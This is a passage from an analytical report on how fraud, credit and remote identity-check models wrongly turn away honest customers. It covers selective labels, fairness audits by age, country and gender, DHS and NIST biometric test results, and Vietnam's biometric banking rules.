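The link between a short record and an inaccurate score probably carries over from mortgages to fraud, but the size of the effect may differ. Borrowers often default because they lose a job or fall ill, while fraudsters act deliberately and try to make their records look normal. A pattern similar to the American one appears in at least one emerging market. In *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues (2024) studied loan default at a Mexican lender that could see applicants' orders on a delivery app. On the same scale as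 the American figures, accuracy was 0.707 for applicants with at most two orders and 0.777 for those with 27 or more.

*TRACK* (2026) studied money-laundering detection, which is closer to fraud detection than mortgage lending is. It gave already trained models progressively more of each legitimate account's history. Scores from models that average over an account's transactions could shift substantially between a partial record and a fuller one. Models that pick out the most informative transactions kept a low false-positive rate throughout. The harm from a short record therefore depends partly on the model's design, although Blattner and Nelson found that redesigning mortgage models would help little.

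### The refusal that nobody corrects

A bank can observe repayment only for the applicants it accepts, which researchers call the selective labels problem. In the records *Hidden Tails* (2026) uses from the American online lender LendingClub, the company rejected 337,277 of 390,644 applications from 2012, or 86%, so nobody knows how those applicants would have repaid.

If the bank leaves refused cases out of its training data, it cannot tell from that data that some of the refusals were mistakes. Recording those cases as fraud can lead to more mistaken refusals.

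Suppose 10,000 people apply in the first month, of whom 100 are fraudsters, and the bank sets its threshold to refuse 5% of honest applicants. It refuses 495 of the 9,900 honest people and 50 of the fraudsters. It accepts the other 50 fraudsters and discovers them later. Because the bank records everyone it refused as a fraudster, its records now show 595 frauds, nearly six times the true number. The remaining 9,405 people are on record as legitimate, and the bank refused none of them, so it sees no wrongful refusals.

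The bank trains a new model on these records, and 10,000 similar people apply in the second month. The model has learned to class people like the 495 as fraudsters, perhaps because many had new SIM cards and no payment history, so it refuses the 495 similar people in the new group. The bank again sets the threshold to refuse 5% of the people its records class as legitimate, which adds another 470. In the second month it therefore refuses 965 honest applicants, or 9.7%, but its own reports still show 5%. Recorded fraud has risen from 595 cases to 1,065, which might well lead a manager to ask for stricter checks, even though there are still only 100 fraudsters a month.

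This example assumes the model learns the wrong lesson perfectly. Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, tested the loop with more than 500,000 real applications to a large bank. They repeatedly retrained a model, treating everyone flagged by earlier versions as a fraudster, a practice they describe as common. The simulated bank believed throughout that its false-positive rate was 5%, but the true rate roughly tripled between the first round and the last.

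For older applicants, the true rate went from 8% to 30%. For younger applicants, the paper gives 15% at both the start and the end, which does not fit a tripling and is probably a misprint. The gap between the age groups tended to widen even when the researchers set a separate threshold for each. The study shows that the loop can occur with real applications and can make errors more unequal. It did not compare people with long and short records, but if a bank's first model makes most of its mistakes on thin-file customers, the later mistakes will probably affect similar people.

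Training labels can be wrong even when no customer has been refused. OCBC labels every customer under a police seizure order as a mule in its training data, and its model uses the number of past police orders as a signal. An honest seller who once received stolen money could therefore be labelled a mule, and the model could then score similar customers as risky. The data also contain 496 customers who were not mules, including some whom analysts had investigated and cleared. Human review therefore feeds some corrections back into the data, but an automatic refusal with no appeal does not.

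Statistical corrections for refused cases help only partly. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 loan applicants, and concludes that it is impossible to determine from the data how the refused applicants would have behaved. *SR-Fraud* (2026), a system for screening payments, estimates the outcomes of blocked payments from a substitute measure. In a test where the true outcomes were known, using the substitute raised the share of fraud caught by 12.3 percentage points, compared with 15 using the true outcomes. However, the system could not identify which individual payments had been blocked by mistake.

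A bank could find out how many of the cases it blocks are legitimate by approving a random sample of them. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes this method and its high cost, since the bank knowingly lets some fraud through. Without a sample like this, a bank that checks its model for fairness may get the wrong answer. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) warns that tests on accepted customers alone can be highly misleading, especially for measures of fairness.

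Blattner and Nelson estimated how rejected mortgage applicants would have repaid by looking at how they repaid their other debts. This worked because over 90% of applicants had some other loan on their credit report. Someone who applies for her first account has no other record to check. If the bank refuses her, her file stays empty, and the next bank she approaches will know just as little about her.

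### When phone and payment data let people in

These problems should be weighed against what banks did before they used models. A lender without a model often demands a credit history or proof of a salary, and a market trader has neither. Payment and phone data can give her another way to show she is reliable.

The Mexican study is good evidence for this. None of the applicants had a standard credit score. Chioda and colleagues combined the applicants' delivery orders with other data, such as phone type and email provider. Their model ranked applicants with an accuracy of 0.752, and the lender decided to adopt it. In an Indian study that they cite, a similar model did less well for people without a credit history (0.674) than for people with one (0.738). In another study, a model based on mobile-phone records did about equally well for both groups.

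Payment records seem to help businesses too. Ghosh, Vallee and Zeng (2021) found that firms that used cashless payments more were more likely to get a loan from an online lender, and paid lower interest. Vota cites research at a large Chinese bank in which AI scoring reduced bias against self-employed and rural borrowers by 27–52% compared with the older rules. However, Vota doubts the result would hold for an African mobile lender with much thinner data.

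Most online lenders, however, still rely on conventional credit scores and have not substantially widened access, according to Chioda and colleagues. The applicants in their study all had accounts with a delivery app, and data on phones and email providers improved the model's accuracy more than the order data did. Repayment records exist only for the 136,062 cards issued from 686,277 applications, so the selective labels problem applies here too.

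The same reasoning should hold for fraud checks, where months of small, regular payments could clear a customer who has no payslip. That would help the trader, who uses her phone for business every day, but would do much less for a neighbour who borrows a basic handset twice a year to collect money from a relative.

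## What fairness audits of fraud and credit models have found

A fairness audit measures whether a model's errors affect some groups more than others. It requires three facts about each case: what the bank decided, whether the case was fraud, and which group the customer belongs to. Banks rarely learn whether the people they refused were committing fraud, and some firms never record the customer's group. As a result, few audits have been published, and the most detailed ones cover online applications for European bank accounts.

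### What a bank can and cannot equalise

An auditor can compare groups in several ways. Equal false-positive rates mean that honest people in every group face the same risk of being wrongly refused. Equal detection rates mean that the model catches the same share of fraud in each group. Equal precision means that flagged people in every group are equally likely to have committed fraud.

Requiring equal refusal rates would be simpler to check but would work badly for fraud. *Multiple Attribute Fairness* (M Y, Ravindran and colleagues, 2022), a study of online payments by researchers at the software company Adobe, found that fraud rates differed significantly between countries. A firm that had to refuse the same share of payments from every country would let through many fraudsters where fraud is common and turn away many honest customers where it is rare.

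Different base rates also make the other three kinds of equality conflict. Pombal and colleagues use an identity that Alexandra Chouldechova published in 2017, which can be written for a single group as:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

FPR is the false-positive rate, p is the group's base rate of fraud, PPV is precision and TPR is the detection rate. The identity follows from counting cases. If 1% of 100,000 applicants are fraudsters, a model with a detection rate of 50% and a precision of 10% catches 500 of the 1,000 fraudsters. Those 500 are a tenth of everyone it flags, so it also flags 4,500 of the 99,000 honest applicants, or 4.5%.

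In a second group of the same size, 2% are fraudsters. With the same detection rate and precision, the model catches 1,000 fraudsters and flags 9,000 of the 98,000 honest applicants, or 9.2%. An honest person in this group is therefore twice as likely to be wrongly refused as one in the first group.

The bank could lower the second group's false-positive rate to 4.5%, but then either precision or detection would differ between the groups. If precision stays at 10%, the model can catch only about 25% of the second group's fraud. If detection stays at 50%, precision in the second group has to rise to 18%, so a flag would be stronger evidence of fraud in that group than in the first. When base rates differ, a bank can equalise at most two of these three measures, unless its model never flags an honest person or never catches a fraudster.

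The false-positive rate is the most relevant measure of who gets shut out, so the account-opening studies below use it. But to equalise it between two groups, the bank may have to accept some people in one group whom it considers riskier than people it refuses in the other.

*An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (Elzayn and Goldin, 2026) calculates how large these conflicts must be. It assumes that, across all customers, scores are real probabilities of fraud. It adds up three gaps between two groups: in average score among honest people, in average score among fraudsters, and in actual fraud rates among people with the same score. Each gap is weighted by how many people it concerns and how mixed the groups are. The total always equals the model's mean squared error multiplied by the difference between one group's share of all fraudsters and its share of all honest people.

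A more accurate model therefore has less total unfairness across the different measures. In tests on standard datasets, many fairness techniques mostly moved unfairness from one measure to another, and those that made the model less accurate tended to increase the total.

But the total can hide a serious problem because gaps in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose two groups are the same size and 1% of each are fraudsters. The model identifies every fraudster in group B but cannot tell fraudsters from honest people in group A, so it gives everyone in group A a score of 0.01. The total is zero because the base rates are equal. Yet a bank that refuses anyone with at least a 1% chance of being a fraudster would refuse all of group A and no honest person in group B. Elzayn and Goldin say that they are not claiming such offsets are ethically acceptable.

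### Older applicants at a European bank

The fullest evidence on fraud models comes from Feedzai, which has a commercial interest in the subject. Its researchers' findings are easier to believe because they reflect poorly on ordinary fraud models.

Jesus and colleagues published a base dataset of artificial bank applications and five variants of it. They added random noise to the bank's records and grouped ages and incomes into bands before generating the artificial records, to protect real applicants' privacy. The artificial records include income and employment status, but the researchers' tests compare applicants over 50 with everyone else.

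In the base dataset, 23% of applicants are over 50, and 1.8% of their applications are fraudulent, twice the 0.9% rate among younger applicants. The researchers trained 100 models without trying to make them fair, each with the usual overall false-positive rate of 5%. The models that caught the most fraud flagged honest older applicants more than three times as often as honest younger ones, which works out at roughly 11% against 3%.

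By the identity, the difference in base rates accounts for a factor of about two. The rest must come from lower precision or a higher detection rate among older applicants.

Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters impersonate older people because the bank gives older customers larger credit lines, so older people are probably not committing this extra fraud themselves. If so, honest older people are refused more often because criminals use their identities, which makes it harder to defend the higher refusal rate by calling the group "riskier".

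The five variants of the base dataset change the sizes of the groups, their fraud rates or how easily the signals separate fraud from honest applications. Many models were fairer when both groups had the same fraud rate. But fairness was about the same with a fivefold difference in fraud rates as with a twofold one, which surprised the researchers. The best models on the base dataset were not always the best on the variants, especially where the bias changed between the training and test months. A model that passes one audit might therefore fail a later one.

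### Why one remedy does not fit every bias

A common remedy is to hide the customer's group from the model. Pombal and colleagues tested when this works by assigning real applications to invented groups and controlling how the groups differed. They trained six types of model.

In one experiment, the fraud rate in one group was two or four times that in the other. The models flagged more of the higher-fraud group's honest members but missed less of its fraud. Either withholding group membership from the models or equalising the fraud rates in the training data was enough to balance the errors between the groups.

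Neither remedy worked when the groups had equal fraud rates but one had better-disguised fraudsters. There was no difference in fraud rates to even out, and hiding group membership from the model widened the gap in false-positive rates. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, were the least fair models in this experiment, although they had been the fairest in the others.

The researchers also relabelled some honest applicants in one group as fraudsters, to imitate a bank that counts its refusals as confirmed fraud. This doubled the group's apparent fraud rate, and models trained on these labels flagged more of its honest members.

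Small groups also make audits less reliable. When Pombal and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, the models were fair on average, but if one group was very small, an individual model could look unfair to either group by chance. If an auditor finds 50 wrongful refusals among 1,000 honest applicants, the measured rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 6.5%. Payments need far larger samples. Even with 10,000 honest payments, ten wrongful blocks are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 0.05% to 0.18%.

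### What it costs to close the gap

Before training a model, developers choose settings such as the type of model and the mix of fraudulent and honest cases it learns from. They usually try many combinations and keep the one that catches the most fraud. In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) also judged each combination on fairness. They trained over 10,000 models on real account applications and required each to flag no more than 5% of honest applicants.

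The fairness measure is the lower of the two age groups' false-positive rates divided by the higher, so 1 means the rates are equal. The table compares searches that ignored fairness with searches that took it into account.

| Search method | Fraud caught, ignoring fairness | Fairness ratio | Fraud caught, counting fairness | Fairness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random trials | 68.1% | 0.45 | 62.6% | 0.69 |
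| Learning from earlier trials | 68.5% | 0.34 | 59.2% | 0.80 |
| Dropping weak candidates early, with fixed weights | 68.4% | 0.35 | 52.6% | 0.81 |
| Dropping weak candidates early, with automatic weights | 68.4% | 0.35 | 64.0% | 0.74 |

The last method offered the best trade-off, more than doubling the fairness ratio while lowering the detection rate by 4.4 percentage points. Cruz and colleagues calculate that it would approve 411 more accounts a month for honest older people. The bank received over 80,000 applications a month, about 1% of them fraudulent, so the method would also miss roughly 37 more fraudulent applications each month.

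Those 411 approvals are probably not a net gain for honest applicants. The 5% ceiling applied both before and after, so if the bank uses its full allowance, it still refuses about as many honest people, but more of them are young. If a fifth of honest applicants are older, the refusal rate for older people would fall from about 10% to 6%, and the rate for younger people would rise from 3.7% to 4.7%. Spreading refusals more evenly may well be worth some extra fraud, but the bank needs a better model or a higher threshold to refuse fewer honest people overall.

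Later work suggests that the loss in detection could be much smaller. In *Fairness-Aware Data Valuation for Supervised Learning*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2023) changed the training data instead of the settings. They gave more weight to applications that were hard to classify as fraud or honest, and to those that revealed little about the applicant's age. Their best result improved fairness by 40 percentage points and reduced fraud detection by less than one. However, they chose the best trade-offs using the test results, whereas a bank has to choose its model before it knows which of next month's applicants are fraudulent.

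Other remedies do badly when fraud is rare. *Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) used the Feedzai base dataset to test an established method that transforms the data to make a model's results fairer. With evenly balanced training data, the model flagged older people 1.18 times as often as younger ones, within the range of 0.8 to 1.2 that researchers often treat as acceptable. But only 2% of the applicants it flagged were fraudulent, and its reported accuracy implies that it flagged about 28% of honest applicants.

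The same paper shows how much an audit depends on where the auditor draws the line between groups. Yalcin and colleagues describe their older group as people aged 50 or more, who make up 4% of their training data and have a fraud rate of 3.5%. Jesus and colleagues describe theirs as people over 50, who make up 23% of the same dataset and have a fraud rate of 1.8%. The two age ranges are almost identical, so at least one of these descriptions is very likely wrong.

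### Refusals by country

A model that treats countries differently may affect customers in poorer countries more. The Adobe model had no direct information about the customer's country, but its false-positive rates still varied by country. M Y and colleagues narrowed the gaps considerably by giving each country its own threshold.

Their definition of fairness is loose, though. A country passes if its false-positive rate is within two standard deviations of the average across countries. If the average were 2% and the standard deviation 1.5 points, a country where the firm refused 5% of honest payments would pass. They also suggest a minimum of 100 transactions for judging a subgroup, which is too few to measure a rate of 1% or less.

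*Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)* (2025) keeps the geographical comparison, grouping card customers by continent, and argues that fairness tests for fraud detection must explicitly allow for different base rates.

These experiments compare people by age or location, not by the length of their financial record. The arithmetic behind them holds for any model, including those used in mobile money. The gaps may be a different size there, since people who apply online to a large European bank have little in common with traders who use basic phones.

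### Evidence from lending

Lenders in emerging markets have published more about how their models treat different groups, though little of it amounts to an audit. *The Effect of AI-Enabled Credit Scoring on Financial Inclusion* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines the large Chinese bank whose AI scoring Vota cites. The bank had judged loan applicants by fixed rules, then added an AI model to those rules for one personal loan but not for a similar one. The researchers compared how approvals and defaults changed for the two loans, so that anything affecting both, such as a stronger economy, would cancel out.

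Among underserved applicants, approvals rose and defaults fell. The model was probably better at telling good borrowers from bad ones, since merely relaxing the bank's rules would be expected to increase defaults. Li and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's more sophisticated methods and to "weak signals", data that lenders do not normally use. Applicants with missing weak signals benefited less, which is consistent with thin records limiting what a model can do.

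This is good evidence that a model can approve more people, but weaker evidence that it is fair, because approvals can rise for everyone while errors stay unequal between groups. The study's abstract does not mention the 27–52% reduction in bias that Vota attributes to it.

The most recent evidence comes from *Cracking the Credit Code* (Singhal and ElShazly, 2026), a report for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's private-sector arm. The lender Eshandi, whose loans average about $20, shared records for the report of more than a million small loan applications in Zambia from 2024. Software uses mobile-money records to score each applicant from 0 to 1 and automatically approves those above 0.9.

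Singhal and ElShazly emphasise that women scored higher than men, especially in rural areas. The difference was 0.0006 overall and 0.0012 among rural borrowers. Gaps this small are statistically significant in a sample of 326,000 people, but they would hardly ever change a decision. The comparison also seems to cover mostly people whom Eshandi had already approved, since its baseline score is about 0.96 and rejected applicants averaged below 0.5. It is therefore weak evidence on whether the model wrongly rejects more women than men.

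Women were also more likely to have had at least four loans, 25% against 22% of men. That suggests Eshandi's female customers are reliable, but it does not show that the model scores them fairly. A better test would compare repayment rates for men and women with the same score. If women repaid more often, their scores would be too low.

The report includes similar hints from Mexico. The credit-card company Vexi approves men and women at similar rates, but women apply less often and are more likely to give up partway through. Both start with credit limits of about $65, but among customers of four years or more, women average $350 and men $320. Singhal and ElShazly read this as a sign that Vexi underestimates women at first. That is possible, but the figures come from surveys of different customers at different stages, and the surveys did not include people who had left or whom Vexi had rejected.

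Elsewhere the evidence comes mostly from firms describing themselves. In India, Kaleidofin tests its models by gender, income and location, but the report describes only the measures the firm uses, not the results. The Kenyan lender Cladfy says it charges women less because they repay better. Another firm told the researchers, "We have not yet performed a formal gender fairness audit." An earlier IFC survey found that only about 60% of financial technology firms collect data by sex.

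One reason is that some firms leave gender out of their models to avoid discrimination, and some laws forbid lenders from using it in decisions. Singhal and ElShazly argue that firms should still collect it for audits. The fraud experiments support this argument, since withholding group membership from a model did not reliably make the model fair, and nobody can check whether a model treats groups fairly without data on who belongs to them.

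### Why a credit audit does not settle the matter

Even a thorough credit audit would not show how the same firm's fraud model behaves. A credit model predicts whether a borrower will repay, while a fraud model estimates whether an applicant is who she claims to be or whether a payment is genuine. A trader with a perfect repayment record could still have a payment stopped because she bought a new phone. Fraud is also usually much rarer than default, so a fraud model's flags tend to include a higher share of false alarms.

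An audit of a credit model can miss exclusion caused by an earlier fraud check. Suppose 1,000 honest men and 1,000 honest women apply for a loan. The fraud check wrongly stops 50 of the men and 150 of the women, and the credit model then approves 60% of those who remain. The lender approves 570 men and 510 women, but an audit of the credit model finds an approval rate of 60% for both because the model's records don't include the applicants stopped by the fraud check.

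After a loan is approved, a fraud model can still wrongly block the payout, a repayment or a later transfer, and loan approval figures would not include these errors.

### The missing audits in mobile money

Vota stated in April 2026 that no one had published false-positive rates by group for any major African mobile-money operator. The Zambian data, published the following month, come closest to a counterexample, but they cover lending decisions by a firm that uses mobile-money records, not fraud checks by an operator.

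The Zambian data partly address another of Vota's complaints, that no mobile-money lender publishes approval and default rates by gender. They include scores, loan sizes and numbers of loans for men and women, but not approval or default rates.

Operators may well audit their own models and keep the results private, but outsiders cannot audit them without data. According to Vota, researchers in Uganda had to invent a mobile-money dataset because operators refused to share real transactions. An older public dataset of simulated mobile payments cannot be used for a fairness audit because, as Jesus and colleagues point out, it has no sensitive attributes, such as age or gender, by which to compare customers.

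Confidentiality is a concern, but it does not prevent all disclosure. Feedzai's researchers published error gaps from a real bank without naming it, and Eshandi shared anonymised records under its own name. Operators might also worry that fraudsters would learn which customers face the lightest checks. They could reduce that risk by publishing totals for broad groups after a delay of some months, without revealing thresholds or signals.

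The most useful first step may be to calculate the share of each group's payments that a control stops, which is simpler than a full audit and does not require knowing which payments were fraudulent. Because fraud is so rare, nearly all the payments that an imprecise control stops are honest, so this share is close to the group's false-positive rate.

Suppose an operator stops 0.1% of payments by app users and 0.3% of payments by customers on basic phones, and fraud is as rare as accepted fraud on Pix, at 0.0056% of payments. Even if basic-phone users made only a tenth of all payments and suffered all the fraud, it would affect 0.056% of their payments. That is too little to explain the gap of 0.2 percentage points between the two rates, so most of the gap must consist of honest payments.

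This shortcut does not work for a control whose alerts are mostly correct, such as OCBC's mule detection. An auditor of such a control needs to know the true outcomes. The shortcut also does not show which group's fraud the operator misses.

For each control, an operator could publish how many payments it checked, stopped and later released, and how long customers waited. It could break these figures down by gender, region, account age and phone type. Operators should already have most of this information from registration and transaction records. Vota suggests that the GSMA, which already surveys operators, also ask them for false-positive rates by gender and place, and that outside evaluators check the systems and publish their methods.

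Regulators could require the same figures from every operator, so that no firm looks worse just because it discloses more. Singhal and ElShazly recommend that regulators supervise trials of new credit models and test them for fairness before a full launch, and regulators could do the same for fraud models. One test they suggest is whether approval rates are equal across groups. For fraud models, it would be better to compare false-positive and detection rates, because equal approval rates can be misleading when fraud rates differ between groups.

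Payment figures would still leave out people who never managed to open an account. Women in low- and middle-income countries were 36% less likely than men to have a mobile-money account in 2024, according to Vota. Some of that gap is unrelated to fraud controls, and nobody can tell how much fraud controls contribute unless operators also count the people they turn away at registration.

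## Identity checks that genuine customers fail

An honest applicant has to prove her identity before the operator has any payments to score. If she applies by phone, software usually checks it in several steps, and failing any one of them can end the application.

### The steps of a remote check

The table lists five common steps. Operators arrange them differently, and some leave steps out or send doubtful cases to staff.

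| Step | What the software does | What a genuine customer needs | How she can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document capture | Photographs the card and reads its text and portrait | A card, a decent camera and enough light | She has no card, or glare and scratches hide the text |
| Forgery detection | Looks for signs of tampering or copying | A card that resembles the genuine ones the software knows | Her card is worn or has an old design |
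| Face match | Compares a selfie with the portrait on the card | A clear portrait that still looks like her | The portrait is tiny, faded or ten years old |
| Liveness check | Tests whether a live person is in front of the camera | A good camera and often a steady connection | The picture is dark, the video stalls or she misunderstands an instruction |
| Database lookup | Compares her details, and sometimes her face or fingerprints, with a national register | A correct record and a phone signal | The register misspells her name, the signal drops or manual work has worn down her fingerprints |

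Active liveness checks require the customer to do something, such as turn her head, while passive checks analyse the image without giving her a task.

Face-matching software can fail to match two images of the same person (a false non-match) or match images of two different people (a false match). Liveness checks also have two error rates. The "bona fide presentation classification error rate" is the share of genuine attempts that the check rejects, and the "attack presentation classification error rate" is the share of attacks that it accepts.

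For a bank looking for fraud, a false non-match is a false positive, because the bank mistakes a genuine customer for an impostor. Face-recognition engineers call the same error a "false negative", so a vendor's low "false-positive rate" may be no guide to how many genuine customers its product turns away.

### What American tests found

The most detailed public tests come from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which invites companies to submit systems and publishes the results without naming the companies. Products sold for the same purpose performed very differently in these tests.

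Forgery detection did worst. *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*, an article on the trade news site Biometric Update, gives the 2025 results for seven systems. Four rejected more genuine cards than DHS considers acceptable, and five accepted too many fakes. One system rejected over 97% of genuine cards but accepted more than 10% of fakes, so a very strict check can also be insecure. The most lenient system rejected 0.6% of genuine cards and accepted 13.8% of fakes.

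The genuine cards came from only two American states. Checking cards might be easier for the software in a country with a single national card, but worn cards and old designs still in use would make it harder.

Face matching systems performed much better. According to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*, ten of 16 systems met all of DHS's minimum standards. Paravision reports a false non-match rate below 0.08% for its entry. But three systems failed to match genuine customers to their own cards more than half the time, possibly because of poor configuration.

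The software often fails before it compares any faces, because it cannot find and crop the portrait on the card. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* attributes 55% of the errors in an earlier round of tests to this step. Rotated portraits were a common problem, according to Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance*. A customer may therefore keep retaking the selfie when the problem is the photo of the card.

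Liveness checks turned away many more genuine people. In the earlier round, 660 volunteers tried six active and 15 passive systems. The median active system passed 85% of genuine users, and the worst passed 41%. Active systems rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 but 20% of those aged 46 and over. The median passive system passed all genuine users, though the worst passed 62%.

The 2025 RIVR round set a limit of 5% on rejections of genuine users. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that two of six active systems and eight of 12 passive ones met this limit. However, only one of the passive systems also accepted few enough attacks. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users. Paravision's passive system rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users and accepted 1.7% of attacks, so a provider that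 buys a good product can reject far fewer genuine users without accepting many more attacks.

DHS also found in the earlier round that liveness error rates differed significantly between phone models. In 2025, the 1,632 volunteers in the face-matching test used an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Each cost several hundred dollars when new. A market trader with a cheap phone and a cracked lens would probably fail more often, but the tests did not include such phones.

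### Country of birth, sex, age and skin tone

The US standards agency NIST continually evaluates face-recognition algorithms. Its web page *FRTE Demographics*, with tables last updated in March 2025, compares false-match rates by region of birth, age and sex, and false non-match rates by region of birth.

In earlier NIST figures, from 2022, the false non-match rate of the worst-affected group was nearly always between one and two times the average across groups, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*. The gaps in false matches were far larger, from about six to over 300 times the average.

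Verihubs, which sells identity checks, quotes an extreme example from NIST's 2022 report. Face-recognition software wrongly matched one in 25,000 pairs of Polish men aged 35 to 50 and, at the same setting, about one in 35 pairs of Nigerian women aged 65 and over, a rate roughly 700 times as high. NIST attributes such gaps partly to training data with too few images of some groups.

When software compares a customer's face with the photo on her own card, a false match makes it easier for someone else, perhaps a relative of the same age and sex, to pass as her, but it doesn't shut her out. Many operators also search each new face against a list of known fraudsters or existing customers, and a false match in that search can get an honest applicant refused.

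If the list contains 10,000 fraudsters and the software wrongly matches one pair of faces in a million, about 1% of honest applicants will match somebody on the list. For a group whose false-match rate is 20 times as high, the figure is about 18%. These figures assume that the search is a series of independent comparisons, but NIST warns that some search software works differently.

An operator could tighten its threshold until false matches were rare in every group. That would increase false non-matches, so more customers would fail to match their own cards.

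False non-matches depend heavily on the photograph. NIST gives the example of poor lighting underexposing a dark-skinned person's face. A camera that nobody adjusts for a very tall or short customer can have a similar effect. Better lighting in an agent's shop might therefore help as much as a better algorithm.

DHS S&T (2022) presented face-recognition tests in which the best systems identified more than 98% of people in every group, but the median system missed the required standard for volunteers with darker skin. The tests did not cover liveness detection.

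There is less evidence on liveness detection. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reports an announcement by Idemia, a French identity company, that its system caught every attack in each sex, race and skin-tone group in the earlier DHS round. That result concerns attacks, so it does not show that the system accepted genuine users equally across those groups.

New Zealand's Department of Internal Affairs did test a liveness check on genuine users, and its *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* found that the check accepted all 148 volunteers from a diverse group. This is encouraging, but with so few people the true rejection rate could still be as high as 2%, or almost 10% for a subgroup of 30.

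### How small failure rates multiply

If a customer has to pass several independent checks, her chance of passing them all is the product of the separate chances:

P(pass all) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

If 97% of genuine customers pass each of the five steps, only about 86% (0.97⁵) pass all five. The operator then turns away about 14,100 of every 100,000 genuine applicants, even though each vendor can truthfully report a 97% pass rate for its own step. If the liveness check instead passes 85%, like the median active system in the earlier DHS tests, the share who pass all five steps falls to 75%.

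Small differences in pass rates between groups grow with each step of an identity check. If there are five steps, people who pass each one 99% of the time have a 95% chance of opening an account. People who pass each one 90% of the time, perhaps because their cards are worn and their cameras are poor, have a 59% chance.

Real failures are not independent. The share of customers who get through can range from 85%, if each customer who fails does so at only one step, to 97%, if the same 3% fail every step. Assuming independence gives a figure close to the bottom of this range, and the true figure is probably higher because a bad camera can spoil several steps at once.

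Retries help only with some failures. If blurred pictures and dropped connections happen at random, allowing two attempts at each step raises the overall pass rate from 86% to 99.6%. But customers whose names are misspelt in a national register will fail however many times they try. An operator that counts failed attempts rather than people can confuse these customers with those who were merely unlucky.

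The same multiplication is why systems use several checks. If two independent steps each accept 10% of attacks, only 1% get past both. Skilled fraudsters weaken this protection by stealing a real card with correct details, which can pass both forgery detection and the database lookup. The face match and liveness check then have to stop them.

### Why deepfakes push providers towards stricter settings

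A convincing deepfake scores closer to a live face on a liveness check than a printed photograph does. To keep stopping the same share of attacks, a provider must then set a stricter threshold, which will reject more real people with poor cameras or bad lighting, as in the earlier bell-curve example.

The provider also has a commercial reason to tighten its identity checks. A missed deepfake may cause a visible loss, but the loss from turning away a genuine customer, like the loss from wrongly declining a payment, is usually not visible.

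Fear of deepfakes has clearly influenced the people who test and buy these systems. SC Media's *DHS ramps up fight against deepfake ID fraud* lists deepfakes among the threats that the 2025 DHS liveness tests addressed. Banks in Vietnam are strengthening payment security partly because of AI, according to Viet Nam News' *Banking sector enhances security amid digital payment boom* (2026). But providers rarely publish their settings, so we can only infer that they have tightened them and turned away more genuine customers as a result.

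A stricter setting may also fail to stop the attack that prompted it. A fraudster can show the camera a deepfake on a second screen, or use software to feed the deepfake into the app in place of the camera's picture, which is called an injection attack. The best defence against an injection attack is to check that the picture came from a real camera. Demanding a sharper or better-lit face does little to stop one and excludes people with cheap phones.

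### Vietnam's 86 million accounts

Since 1 July 2024, customers across Vietnam's banking system have had to pass a biometric check to send more than 10 million dong (about $400) in one electronic transfer, or more than 20 million dong in a day. The bank typically compares a scan of the customer's face with data from the chip in their national identity card.

The rule affected few payments at first. The State Bank of Vietnam, the central bank, reported that just over 8% of transactions on 5 July 2024 needed a biometric check. Customers made the rest with a one-time code, as before. The limit therefore exempted most small payments, which probably protected many poorer customers.

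Later rules went much further, requiring banks from 1 January 2026 to block all online and mobile banking for customers without verified biometric data, VietNamNet reports. The block applied to people with old nine-digit identity cards, expired documents, missing biometric data, or biometric data that did not match their card, none of which is good evidence of fraud.

Blocked customers could still use a bank counter, which is a short errand in central Hanoi but could take most of a day from a remote village. They could also verify themselves at home if their phone had the short-range wireless reader needed to read the card's chip, but many cheap models lack one.

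The campaign drew most attention for a plan to delete 86 million accounts. In June 2025, Vietnam had about 200 million accounts, and banks had verified 113 million personal ones and 711,000 belonging to organisations. They were to start deleting the rest on 1 September.

Reports disagree about what those accounts were. VietnamPlus describes them as unverified or long frozen, while Thanh Bình's *More than 86 million unidentified bank accounts will be deleted* describes them as both unverified and long without transactions. Only the second description rules out accounts in weekly use. The first fits the figures better, because 86 million is the total number of accounts minus the verified ones. Many were surely forgotten, duplicate or fraudulent, but the State Bank's published figures do not show how many were in use.

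Later figures also cast doubt on the claim that banks deleted 86 million accounts. Lê (2026), in *NHNN*, reports that Vietnam had 256.7 million personal payment accounts at the end of June 2026, nearly 33 million more than a year earlier, which implies about 224 million in mid-2025. If banks had then deleted 86 million, they would have had to open roughly 119 million new accounts within a year to reach the 2026 total, more than one for every person in the country. The total might include closed accounts, but more likely most of the deletions never happened.

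In August 2026 the State Bank of Vietnam was still seeking a rule to let banks close accounts after three years without a transaction, according to Viet Nam News' *SBV moves to close dormant bank accounts to curb financial fraud* (2026). The existing decree allowed closure only in a few cases, such as when the holder died, asked for it or broke the rules. Some banks had their own policies of suspending, converting or closing accounts after as little as six months of inactivity.

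Many customers also verified late. Lê reports that banks had verified over 173 million individual customer records by 11 September 2026, about 60 million more than the personal accounts verified in June 2025. Some of these records belong to new customers, and one person can have records at several banks, so the increase doesn't show how many people returned. But it makes it unlikely that everyone who was unverified in 2025 was a fraudster or a ghost customer.

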